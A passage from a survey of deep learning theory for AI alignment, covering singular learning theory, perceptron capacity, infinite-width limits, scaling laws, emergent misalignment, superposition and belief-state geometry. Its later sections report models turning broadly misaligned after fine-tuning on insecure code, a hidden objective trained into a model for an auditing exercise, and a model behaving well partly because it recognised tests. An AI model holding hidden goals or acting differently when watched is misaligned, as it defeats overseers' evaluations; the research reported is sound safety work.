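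Wang and Murfet also added "almost equal" sequences, which have two extra brackets of one kind and in which closing brackets outnumber opening ones for more of the sequence. They expected these to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but the LLC fell for both solutions, and much further for nesting. Average accuracy still rose as predicted, to 49.7%, because the gap between the two LLCs changed in nesting's favour. They suggest that the data changed too much for the linear approximation to hold.

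It is still remarkable that the researchers could push networks towards either rule without showing them any examples on which the rules disagree. Such a method would be very useful to a developer who can't think of every situation in which a shortcut would fail.

Wang and Murfet already had networks that had learned each rule, and they knew which was which because they had tested them on the missing sequences. A developer worried about a hidden shortcut may have no example of a network that uses it or of one that doesn't, and no test to tell them apart. Even with these advantages, average accuracy with the better dataset was about half.

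### Agents that learn by trial and error

Much of the concern about AI involves agents that learn from rewards. Watanabe's theorems don't directly cover them, because an agent's actions determine what data it sees. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free-energy formula to them by replacing the loss with regret, which is how much less reward an agent gets than it would under the best available policy.

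The same rule for when the posterior switches then applies, with episodes in place of examples. If the LLC gap is 20 and the regret gap is 0.01, the posterior switches from a simple policy to a better but more complicated one at about 19,800 episodes. If the situations in which the simple policy fails are ten times rarer, the regret gap is 0.001 and the switch comes at about 248,000. An agent may therefore keep a flawed policy for a very long time if the flaw rarely reduces its reward in training.

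Elliott and colleagues predicted that during ordinary training by gradient descent, regret would stay level for a while and then drop suddenly, and that the LLC would rise at each drop. They tested both predictions on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11 × 11 grid, with the cheese in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. In one typical training run, the mouse first moved up or left at random. Later it headed reliably for the top-left area, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was.

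Both predictions were correct, though researchers had already seen agents learn in stages. The prediction about the LLC is more specific, but other theories also predict that networks learn simple solutions before complicated ones, so the result doesn't favour SLT over all of its rivals. Once the mouse had learned to go straight to the cheese, the estimated LLC drifted downwards in every run while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. SLT hadn't predicted this drift, so a change in the LLC isn't always a sign of a change in behaviour.

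The theorem also requires that no possible episode turn out better than the best policy does on average from the same starting point, and many realistic tasks don't meet this condition. It holds for the mouse, whose moves always have the same effect, but fails in a game of chance, where even a bad player sometimes gets lucky and beats the best player's average. The formula needs a further condition to describe policies that are not the best available, including the simple ones an agent learns first. Elliott and colleagues say that researchers have to check this further condition case by case, and that nobody has yet worked out how the theorem relates to gradient descent.

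### Criticisms and replies

Joar Skalse, whose theorem on unhackable proxies appeared earlier, argued in 2023 that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise. In Skalse's view, Watanabe's λ/n formula for a Bayesian learner's error doesn't explain why networks do well on the problems people care about. An explanation would have to show that the functions networks favour resemble the ones people want them to learn.

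In Lau and colleagues' artificial example, a random lookup table has a lower LLC than a function that copies its input, which supports Skalse. Furman and Lau also concede that nobody knows whether the link between the LLC and generalisation holds outside Bayesian learning. A defender can reply that alignment researchers only need to know which of several solutions a given dataset will favour, and that in the bracket experiment the gap in LLC moved in the same direction as the networks' behaviour both times. This reply is reasonable, but the experiment covers only one pair of rules.

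The objection is stronger for alignment than for statistics. The theorem assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, but the dangerous cases are those where the distribution has changed. Both rules fit the bracket data perfectly, so even an exact LLC would have shown only which rule the network was likely to learn, not which one the developers intended.

Other doubts concern developmental interpretability, which Hoogland, Murfet and others proposed in 2023 as a way to understand networks by studying the stages in which their structure forms. This would be much harder if dangerous tendencies emerged gradually, or if a large network went through thousands of small transitions at once. Hoogland and colleagues agree that only large changes are likely to appear in the LLC of a whole network, and they expect changes in larger models to be more gradual. Measuring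 single heads and single tokens partly addresses this problem, but nobody has shown that it would detect something as diffuse as a goal.

SLT researchers also use "phase transition" loosely. In physics, a perfectly abrupt transition requires an infinite system. By Chen and colleagues' equation, the odds shift fairly gradually, from 6 to 1 in favour of the pentagon at 500 examples to 6 to 1 in favour of the hexagon at 700. Elliott and colleagues apply the term to any rapid change between plateaus in training. Chen and colleagues distinguish transitions in the posterior, which have a mathematical definition, from jumps in training. Their hypothesis connecting the two is still unproved, but using the same term for both could easily mislead readers into thinking otherwise. Hoogland and colleagues avoid the problem by writing mostly of stages, one of which lasted 8,500 steps.

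The doubts about the sampler apply to every experiment on a nonlinear network. A negative estimate is an obvious sign of trouble, but a wrong estimate can also look plausible. The usual reply is that researchers keep using the estimates to find things they can confirm in other ways, such as the head that specialised in code. That supports using the LLC to decide where to look, but gives much less support to a safety argument that depends on the estimate's value, because if the estimate missed something, researchers would have no finding to confirm.

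Most of the evidence also comes from one group. Daniel Murfet is an author of the papers on the toy model, the stages, the refined LLC, the brackets and the mouse. It would help if more people outside the group tried to reproduce the main results, because Cai found that the choice of baseline could reverse the direction of an LLC curve.

### What the developers now claim

Hoogland and Murfet did much of this work at Timaeus, a research organisation founded in October 2023. In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had verified basic predictions of SLT and extended its methods to models with billions of parameters. The group had feared that large models would require an impractical number of samples. A few hundred often gave consistent results, though these could still be wrong.

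Timaeus acknowledged that neither achievement had yet made AI safer. It hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements in leading models within 6 to 12 months. One project, with the UK government's AI Security Institute, would test whether a model does well on a test because it has memorised the answers or learned something general. Another would work out how far a thief could compress a stolen model. Both goals are useful and well defined. Success at either would be better evidence of practical value than finding another staircase in a small network. The experiments on patterning and reinforcement learning that followed in January 2026 still used small models.

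In June 2026 Murfet, Hoogland and others from Timaeus helped to found Resolution, a larger organisation that combines several approaches to alignment theory. The founders wrote that SLT "cannot itself provide the full picture". In their view, it might help developers learn when to intervene in training to have the most influence on a model's behaviour, but it would not establish what that behaviour should be. They hope that other research, such as work on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, will do that.

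The bracket experiment supports this assessment. Wang and Murfet found a way to move networks towards counting or towards nesting, and they knew which to choose because they had decided beforehand that nesting was the right answer. Their method also moved networks towards counting, the wrong answer, much more effectively than towards nesting.

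## What statistical mechanics predicts about neural networks

Singular learning theory began with theorems, and researchers only later tried to measure the quantities in them. Work on neural networks in statistical mechanics, which derives a large system's behaviour from the statistics of its many parts, began instead with calculations. In the 1980s physicists calculated properties of very simple networks with a method that nobody could justify. Mathematicians have now proved one of the physicists' best-known answers, which makes it a good test of how far to trust such methods.

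### An impossible answer and a better one

A perceptron is a model of a single neuron that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total is positive and no otherwise. Suppose it has N weights, each either +1 or −1, and has to learn M random patterns, each with a randomly chosen correct answer. It can store the patterns if some choice of weights gets every answer right. Its capacity is the largest M for which such a choice exists, divided by N.

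A counting argument shows that the capacity can't be above 1 pattern per weight. There are 2ᴺ choices of weights, and each has an even chance of getting a random pattern right, so on average 2ᴺ/2ᴹ choices get all M patterns right. With 1,000 weights and 1,020 patterns, that average is about one in a million, so almost certainly no choice works.

The capacity could be lower than the average suggests, because an average can be far above what usually happens. If one list of patterns in 1,000 left a million choices of weights and the others left none, the average would be 1,000, although nearly every list would be impossible to store. Huang (2024) explains a similar effect in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*. The surviving choices lean in a shared direction that varies from list to list, and lists with an unusual lean dominate the average.

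Physicists therefore average log Z, where Z is the number of surviving choices, because a few huge values have much less effect on a logarithm. (They first penalise errors instead of forbidding them, so that Z is never zero.) This average is hard to calculate directly, and the replica method reaches it through powers of Z:

log Z = the limit of (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n shrinks to 0

If Z is 100, for example, the right-hand side is 4.71 for n = 0.01 and 4.62 for n = 0.001, while log Z is 4.61. The calculation goes as follows:

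1. Work out the average of Zⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Z² counts pairs of surviving choices and Z³ counts triples, so this means studying n copies, or replicas, of the perceptron that all face the same patterns.
2. Guess how similar the copies' weights are to one another, because the average depends on it.
3. Take the resulting formula, which makes sense for whole numbers, and let n shrink to 0.

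The last step has no general justification, since two formulas can agree at every whole number and differ in between. But the guess about similarity caused trouble first. Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida assumed that every two copies are equally similar and got a capacity of 4/π, about 1.27, which is impossible. They also showed that the assumption had to fail.

In *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, Krauth and Mézard (1989) noticed that the same formula gives a negative entropy beyond about 0.83. Entropy here is the logarithm of the number of surviving choices, so a negative value would mean that this number is between zero and one, which is impossible. They then tried a different guess, that the copies fall into groups and are more alike within a group than between groups. This put the capacity at the point where the entropy reaches zero, about 0.833. They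 wrote only that their solution "might be exact".

They had some independent support. If the weights can take any values with a fixed total length, the possible choices form a sphere, and Gardner had already calculated what fraction of it stores a given number of patterns. The ±1 choices are 2ᴺ points on this sphere, so the last of them should stop storing the patterns when the fraction falls to about 1/2ᴺ, which gives 0.85. *The space of interactions in neural networks* (Mézard, 1989) had also rederived Gardner's result for the sphere without using replicas. But simulations of small networks gave an estimate of 0.75 ± 0.05, which barely fitted the prediction.

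### Thirty-seven years to a proof

Mathematicians took a long time to get close to 0.833. In 1998 Kim and Roche proved only that the capacity stays some fixed distance above 0 and below 1, whereas physicists had given it to three decimal places. Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, showed that 0.833 is a lower bound, with two qualifications. For any ratio of patterns to weights below 0.833, they proved that the chance of storing the patterns doesn't vanish as the network grows, but not that it approaches certainty. They also assumed that a particular function of one variable stays below zero except at two points. Under the same assumption, later work by other mathematicians showed that the chance does approach certainty.

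Huang proved the matching upper bound on the condition that a function of two variables is never positive on an infinite plane. Without that condition, the best upper bound was 0.847. Plots suggested that both conditions were true, but a plot covers only finitely many points and includes rounding errors.

In July 2026, Shmalo's *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* verified both conditions with interval arithmetic, in which a computer carries guaranteed upper and lower limits through every calculation. Two AI systems did most of the work. The capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600, as Krauth and Mézard had predicted.

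Krauth and Mézard's analysis also suggested that solutions are "frozen", and later physicists sharpened this into the claim that a typical solution has no other solution near it. In October, *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) proved this claim for any ratio of patterns to weights. A rough version of the argument starts with a solution that has 10,000 weights. It gets something like 100 patterns right by so small a margin that reversing one weight could make them wrong. If each of these patterns independently had a one in four chance of becoming wrong, all of them would stay right after a given reversal with probability (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. With only 10,000 weights to reverse, it is very unlikely that any single reversal would produce another solution.

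This is a very good record for an unjustified method, but physicists also had unusually good ways of catching mistakes. They knew 1.27 was wrong because the value could not exceed 1, and they knew an entropy could not be negative. A theorist who calculated how often a network would deceive its users would have no such limits to check the answer against.

The freezing theorem also shows a weakness of statements about typical cases. In 2015 physicists reported that the perceptron has rare regions crowded with solutions, and argued that successful learning algorithms end up there. Consistent with this, Gong and Li found that such solutions make up an exponentially small share of the total. A theory can therefore be exactly right about the typical solution and still be a poor guide to the solution that training finds, which is what matters for safety.

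### Choosing the wrong infinity

The perceptron has one neuron, and its patterns are random. Theorists usually simplify networks with many neurons by letting the number of neurons in each layer go to infinity. The first such limit they could solve left out something essential.

In a simple model, a network's output is the sum of n neurons' activities, each multiplied by a random positive or negative number of size about 1 and then by 1/√n. Before training, the random terms partly cancel and add up to only about √n, so the scaling keeps the output about the same size for any large n. Training shifts all the activities in directions that help, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. If each activity shifts by just 1/√n, the output shifts by n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1. With 100 neurons, each has to shift by about 0.1, and with 10,000 by only 0.01. As n goes to infinity, the change in each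 neuron shrinks to zero, but the network still learns its task.

In this limit, training on one input changes the output on another in proportion to a fixed number, the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the two outputs depend on the parameters. This lets theorists calculate the trained network's average error on new data, and their calculations match experiments on networks close to the limit.

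But a network whose neurons don't change can't learn new features, and learning features is a large part of what makes neural networks useful. Simon and colleagues note that calculations in this limit often greatly overestimate how much data a network needs.

Theorists found a better limit by multiplying the output by 1/n instead of 1/√n. Each neuron then has to shift by about 1 to change the output by 1, whatever the network's width, because n × (1/n) × 1 = 1. Theorists call networks in this regime "rich" and those with frozen features "lazy".

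Both kinds of behaviour occur in finite networks. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons' weights grew and lined up with those of the three neurons. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

Someone who measured only the loss might have thought the frozen limit a success. Physics-style models of alignment could mislead in the same way, because removing the behaviour of interest may be what makes a limit solvable. The same problem has come up with very deep networks. Dividing each layer's contribution by the depth gives one limit, dividing it by the square root of the depth gives another, and it isn't yet clear which is more important.

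The order in which limits are taken can matter too. If the number of parameters goes to infinity while the dataset stays the same size, the network can fit all its data perfectly, and the theory doesn't describe how performance improves with size. Most of this research relies on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that real networks are noisy approximations to infinite ones. They say a benefit that a network could get only from being finite would refute it.

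Recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning, the further training developers give a language model after its main training, happens close to the frozen limit. Much safety training is fine-tuning, so the simpler theory of that limit might describe safety training better than it describes the main training.

### How training stays at the edge

Gradient descent on a loss of ½sx² is stable only while the curvature s is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The largest curvature in real networks rises to about this value and stays there.

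A small example shows why the curvature doesn't keep rising. Let the loss be ½sx², where training can change both x and the curvature s. The slope with respect to s is ½x², so each step lowers s by ηx²/2, where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, the stability boundary is at s = 20. Suppose training starts slightly above it, at s = 21 and x = 0.1. At first x grows by about 10% a step, switching sign each time. Wider swings lower s faster, and by the time the size of x reaches about 1.5, s has fallen below 20. The swings then die away, leaving s at about 18.9. In a real network, other forces push the curvature up again, so the process repeats.

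Theorists have turned this into a simpler description of training, in which the parameters move smoothly downhill on the loss plus a penalty for curvature. The step size determines the strength of the penalty. Simon and colleagues report that this description closely follows the whole of training for realistic networks when each step uses all the data. Developers of large models use a small batch of examples at each step, but theorists have extended the description to that case only in more specialised settings.

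For safety research, the benefit so far is indirect, mainly a clearer idea of how the step size affects which solution a network reaches.

### Settings that carry over to larger models

The work on infinite width had a practical result for developers of large models, who have to choose settings such as the learning rate (the step size η) before training. Trying many values on a very large model would be far too expensive, and in the usual set-up the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider.

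Suppose a neuron has d inputs, and each training step changes every weight by about η in the direction that helps. These changes add up, so the neuron's weighted sum moves by about ηd. For that movement to stay the same size in a wider network, η must be proportional to 1/d. The maximal update parametrisation (μP) gives scaling rules like this for every layer, so that features keep changing during training at any width. Developers can then tune a small model and use the same base settings on a large one.

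*Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026) applies the method to new designs. It sets the learning rate for hidden layers to the base rate times 64/d, where d is the layer's width, so a layer of width 1,024 gets a sixteenth of the base rate. In each of the three designs tested, the base rate that worked best for a model with half a million parameters also worked best at larger sizes. Each test used two random starting points.

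However, the theory may not be why μP works. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that its assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training in the cases where developers most need it, such as language models. For the rest of training, weight decay, a long-standing technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, kept changes consistent across widths. They concluded that μP acts mostly as a form of warmup, in which training starts with smaller steps, and they could largely replace it with a modified warmup schedule.

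Theory has been less helpful with weight decay itself. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) lists three conflicting published rules for scaling it. If a developer quadruples the amount of data without changing the model, one rule cuts weight decay to a quarter, another halves it, and the third leaves it unchanged. None of them fits the observation that larger models do better with more weight decay.

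Hyperparameter transfer is still the clearest practical success of this kind of theory, since the infinite-width calculation led to a rule that saves money. But a useful rule is weaker evidence for a theory than a correct explanation. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't fully account for how well the rule works, because real networks are much narrower than the mathematics assumes. Safety researchers who hoped to measure something on a small model and rely on it in a large one would want to know why the rule works as well as it does.

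### Smooth losses and uneven skills

The best-known regularity in deep learning is that, within a family of similar models, the loss on new data falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.076 for parameters, so ten times as many parameters multiplied the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84.

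Theorists have several explanations for the power law, but none that reliably gives the exponent in realistic settings. One explanation is that fitting the data requires many separate skills, some much more often than others. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a), and a network with room for n skills learns the n most common. The remaining loss is the combined frequency of the others, roughly proportional to 1/n^a. This is a power law, but its exponent a comes from the assumption about the data. Predicting it would require measuring how common the skills are, and nobody has a list of them. Other explanations rely on the geometry of the data or on superposition, and the exponent may also depend on the network's design and the training algorithm.

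In the skills example, the network learns each skill abruptly once it has enough capacity for it, but the loss falls smoothly because it is a sum over many skills. Even a perfect prediction of the loss would therefore not show which skill comes next. Safety researchers usually care much more about particular skills, such as writing malicious code, than about the total loss.

Predictions for particular tasks are much worse. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed published attempts and found that performance on a task scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

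Some of the unpredictability comes from how people score tasks. If a model gets each word of a ten-word answer right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, so a gradual improvement looks like a sudden jump. The same problem affects claims that a model has suddenly turned bad.

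### Emergent misalignment as a phase transition

Such a claim is the closest this line of work has come to alignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to answer programming requests with insecure code. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. When asked whether it was aligned with human values, it answered "No". They discovered this by accident during another project. According to the notes to the journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the name uses "emergent" in the machine-learning sense, so the name itself isn't a claim about physics.

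In 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues reported something like a phase transition. They trained very small adapters, which are sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed, and saw a sharp change between well-behaved and misaligned models. If this were a phase transition in the physicist's sense, the same order parameter should mark it each time.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with about 14 billion parameters, on 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Some runs trained the model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, and others used the opposite order. At every 25th saved checkpoint, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and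 for coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

The candidate order parameter measured how sharply the adapter's path was turning. It was the cosine of the angle between two arrows drawn from the adapter's current position, one to where it was five steps earlier and the other to where it would be five steps later. The cosine is −1 if the path is straight, 0 if it turns a right angle and 1 if it doubles back.

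During the first round of risky training, this number jumped at about step 200. It didn't jump in the later rounds, although the safe training changed the model's behaviour dramatically. An order parameter should change every time the system changes phase, as magnetisation does in a magnet, so this number would be a poor one. Rao and colleagues also looked for the spike in the size of the loss gradient that Turner and colleagues had reported, and found only one, which they considered spurious. They concluded that these signs do not consistently accompany misaligned behaviour.

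The behaviour was also less clear than it had looked. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it then resisted further risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery mostly disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. A theorist who modelled the original curves would have been explaining, in part, the effect of answer length.

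Their negative result covers only one base model and mostly one dataset, and the cut-off scores could hide or exaggerate a gradual change. But it does show that a sudden change in an internal quantity during one run is weak evidence of a phase transition in alignment.

Other researchers disagree about which models show the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. But Rao and colleagues reproduced it in a much smaller model, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and sizes. A proper theory of the transition would specify which quantity must reach a critical value, and researchers currently disagree about whether that quantity is model size.

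*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* is more useful to a developer than the phase-transition studies, and it offers two remedies that didn't need statistical mechanics. The models learned their intended task before they became broadly misaligned, so in most cases stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the performance. Where a developer couldn't stop early, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

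### Numbers that change and numbers that warn

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes two other summary numbers. S measures how much a model's answers vary between the characters it plays, and R measures how consistent they are for a single character. Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered R by 65% on average and pushed S far outside its usual range. Fine-tuning on secure code lowered R by less and left S near its original value. This control makes S and R better candidates than a turning adapter, because it shows that not all fine-tuning on code has the same effect. But comparing models only before and after fine-tuning can't show whether the change was abrupt or could have been predicted.

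A single number may not be enough to describe misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that models can become misaligned in qualitatively different ways depending on the fine-tuning data, and it measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. It also says researchers still can't explain why narrow fine-tuning has such broad effects.

Researchers have so far described emergent misalignment in terms of phase transitions, but none of the studies described here predicted how many training steps or examples would make a model misaligned. Turner and colleagues found a sharp change and then looked for signs of it inside the model. Physicists can predict such transitions for some simpler networks. *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of energy-based models* (Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues, 2024) derives a series of transitions mathematically for simplified versions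 of a small image-generating network, then compares the results with training on real data.

If fine-tuning does happen close to the frozen limit, something similar might be possible for language models. A researcher could use the neural tangent kernel to calculate, before fine-tuning began, the first-order effect of training on an insecure program on the model's answer to a question about values. In that limit, though, the model's outputs change gradually, so a truly abrupt transition would be evidence that the limit doesn't apply.

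A less ambitious aim is to get a warning shortly before a transition. Hennick and Corlouer's *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* proposes a quantity called spectral heat capacity and proves that it gives early warning of one class of transitions. The proof relies on critical slowing down, which means that a system near such a transition recovers slowly from disturbances. For example, on the loss ½sx² with learning rate η = 0.1, a disturbance halves in about seven steps when s = 1, but takes nearly 700 when s = 0.01. If s falls towards zero as a transition approaches, the slower recovery is a sign that the transition is near.

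They cover only second-order transitions, in which the order parameter changes continuously. When a system jumps between two separate states, each can remain stable right up to the switch, so there may be no slowing down to detect. The pentagon and hexagon were separate states of this kind. The other 2026 paper called *Emergent Misalignment* tracked a 7-billion-parameter model at every saved checkpoint of fine-tuning and found that false statements about medicine rose sharply before malicious behaviour did. That rise might be a usable warning sign even without a theory. To find out, researchers would have to choose a threshold in advance and test it on models and datasets they hadn't used to choose it.

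## Toy models checked against trained networks

Researchers unexpectedly found emergent misalignment in a large model, and theorists then looked for a simple account of it. Research can also start with a toy model, which a theorist analyses completely before checking whether trained networks behave like it. Work on superposition, belief states and heuristic arguments has taken this approach, with very different results.

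### Five features in two dimensions

Many neurons in large language models respond to several unrelated things, which makes the networks much harder to understand. Neurons that respond to one recognisable thing, such as a dog's snout, seem to be rare. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suspected that networks were storing more features than they had dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, they built a toy model to find out when this would improve a network's performance.

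It is the model that Chen and colleagues later studied with six inputs, but here there are five, one for each feature. Each feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list, x, into two numbers, Wx, and rebuilds it as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of adjustable weights, and its columns are the features' arrows in the plane. Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared error in the rebuilt list, with errors on more important features counting more.

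When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

A short calculation shows how the pentagon can work. Suppose the arrows are about 1.2 units long, every offset is −0.45, and only the first feature is active, with a value of 1. Before the offsets, the network's readings are 1.45 for the first feature, 0.45 for its two neighbours and −1.17 for the other two. The offsets bring the first reading down to 1 and the neighbours' down to 0, and ReLU sets the negative readings to 0, so the output matches the input. The output is less accurate when the feature has a smaller value, and worse still when several features are active at once, so the arrangement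 is useful only if features are usually absent.

Elhage and colleagues then shrank the problem to two features and one dimension, where they could calculate the loss of each arrangement. Here is a simple version of the calculation for two equally important features, each active with probability p:

- **Store one feature and always guess the average for the other.** The loss is p/3 − p²/4.
- **Store both, pointing in opposite directions.** The network makes mistakes only when both are active, and the loss is p²/3.

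Storing both features is better when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, p has to be below 0.16. At the boundary, the best length for the second feature's arrow jumps from 0 to 1. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance, discarded the worst, and saw the same sharp boundary. Physicists would call this a first-order transition, because the optimum switches from one solution to a separate one.

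Elhage and colleagues went ahead without an exact definition of a feature. They considered three definitions and preferred the last, a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admitted that this was slightly circular and thought it "important to not prematurely attach to a definition". The geometry they found seemed to them almost too elegant to be true, and they said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

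An explanation of why larger models have lower losses may have carried over from toy models to trained networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained similar toy models with 1,000 features. The arrows again had lengths close to 0 or 1, and the more common features were more likely to be stored. When a network stores far more features than it has dimensions, most of its error comes from overlaps between arrows. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width should halve this error. The losses of several families of open language models fell with width in roughly this way. Unlike the explanation based on separate skills, this one doesn't require knowing how common each skill is.

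### Reversing the toy model

If a trained network stores its features in superposition, researchers might be able to recover them. A sparse autoencoder, one of the methods Kirchner compared, attempts this. It turns the activations h of one layer into a much longer list f, mostly zeros, and rebuilds h by adding up one direction for each nonzero entry. Training minimises

(squared error in rebuilding h) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

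where λ sets the price of using features. In a pentagon with arrows of length 1, for instance, an activation along the first arrow could come from the first feature at strength 1. It could equally come from the two neighbouring features at strength 1.62 each. Both explanations rebuild the activation exactly, but the first costs λ and the second 3.24λ, so the autoencoder prefers the first. This is the right answer if real features are sparse, as the toy model assumes.

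In 2023 researchers at the AI company Anthropic used this method to extract more than 4,000 features from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. A year later they extracted millions from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. One feature responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in English and other languages. When the researchers amplified this feature, the model generated claims that it was the bridge. Other features responded to bugs in code, flattery and deception.

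It was already clear in 2024 that the autoencoders were losing information. OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When its researchers replaced the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. An auditor who examined only the features would therefore have missed some of what GPT-4 uses to predict text.

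In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind tried to use autoencoder features to detect harmful requests. A linear probe, a single direction fitted to labelled examples, did better, even on kinds of request that were not among the examples. The team announced that it would give research on autoencoders a lower priority.

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, the test Kirchner later suggested for condensation. For one large autoencoder on a language model with 8 billion parameters, only about 30% of the features matched. Thomas Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights produced features that scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained transformers. A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so the fact that a feature looks meaningful is weak evidence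 that the network uses it.

These results weaken the hope that autoencoders would list a model's true features. They count less against using autoencoders to find things that nobody thought to look for. A probe needs labelled examples, so a developer has to know what to label. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, four teams tried to discover a hidden objective that the organisers had trained into a model. Three succeeded, and examining autoencoder features was among the methods that worked.

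Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for features that had grown stronger during the last part of training. Some of these features represented fake or suspicious situations. When the researchers suppressed representations of this kind, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which is evidence that part of its good behaviour depended on recognising that it was being tested.

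A LessWrong reviewer ranked toy models of superposition above all of deep learning theory. That is plausible if the measure is use inside AI companies, though the rules for transferring settings from small models to large ones are a serious competitor. But the ranking gives the toy model too much credit as a theory. Statisticians and neuroscientists had been recovering sparse features from overlapping signals since the 1990s, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that superposition wasn't a new idea. Their model gave people a good reason to try an old method on language models, but it didn't predict how well the method would work. Researchers learned of the disappointing results in 2025 from experiments.

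### A fractal predicted in advance

The pentagon surprised Elhage and colleagues, who explained it afterwards. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues calculated a much more complicated shape first and then looked for it. Adam Shai co-founded Simplex, a research organisation that applies computational mechanics to AI. Computational mechanics is a branch of physics that studies what an observer must remember about a process's past to predict its future.

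Suppose a hidden machine is always in state A, B or C. At each step it has a 90% chance of staying where it is and a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two states. It then prints a letter, which matches its state 85% of the time and is each of the other two letters 7.5% of the time. An observer who sees only the letters can never be sure of the state, but can work out a probability for each one. These three probabilities are the observer's belief state.

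Before any letters appear, the belief is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). After an A it is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A makes it about (0.975, 0.013, 0.013), whereas a B would make it (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, so every sequence of letters leads to a point. Each new letter moves the point by a fixed rule, so the beliefs that follow an A form a shrunken, distorted copy of the whole pattern, as do those that follow a B or a C. Each copy contains smaller copies, which makes the pattern a fractal.

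Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on letters from a process of this kind, called Mess3. They trained it only to predict the next letter and gave it no information about hidden states. Their theory implied that it would have to keep track of the belief state anyway, and that the fractal should appear in its residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. They tested this as follows:

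1. Feed the network all possible sequences up to its maximum length and record the residual stream at every position.
2. Calculate the correct belief state for each sequence.
3. Use linear regression to find the flat projection of the recorded numbers that best matches the calculated beliefs.
4. Plot the projected points.

The plot closely resembled the predicted fractal. Although the regression in step 3 uses the right answers, it probably did not create the resemblance by itself, because a linear map can only rotate, stretch and flatten the points, and it applies the same transformation to every sequence. The match also improved during training as the network's predictions improved.

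A second process provided a harder test because some of its belief states give the same odds for the next letter but different odds for later ones. A network that stored only what it needed for its next prediction could merge these states. The trained network kept them apart, although Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations of several layers to see the whole pattern. This result is more interesting for safety because it means a network's internal state can contain information about the future that its next output doesn't reveal.

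### Extending the prediction

Later work made the predictions more detailed. An observer can update a belief one letter at a time, but a transformer's attention heads process all the earlier letters in parallel. In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski, Shai and others worked out how a belief update would look under that restriction. They predicted a distorted version of the fractal and found it at an intermediate point in small trained transformers. The theory could therefore predict something about how the network calculates beliefs, as well as the beliefs it ends up with.

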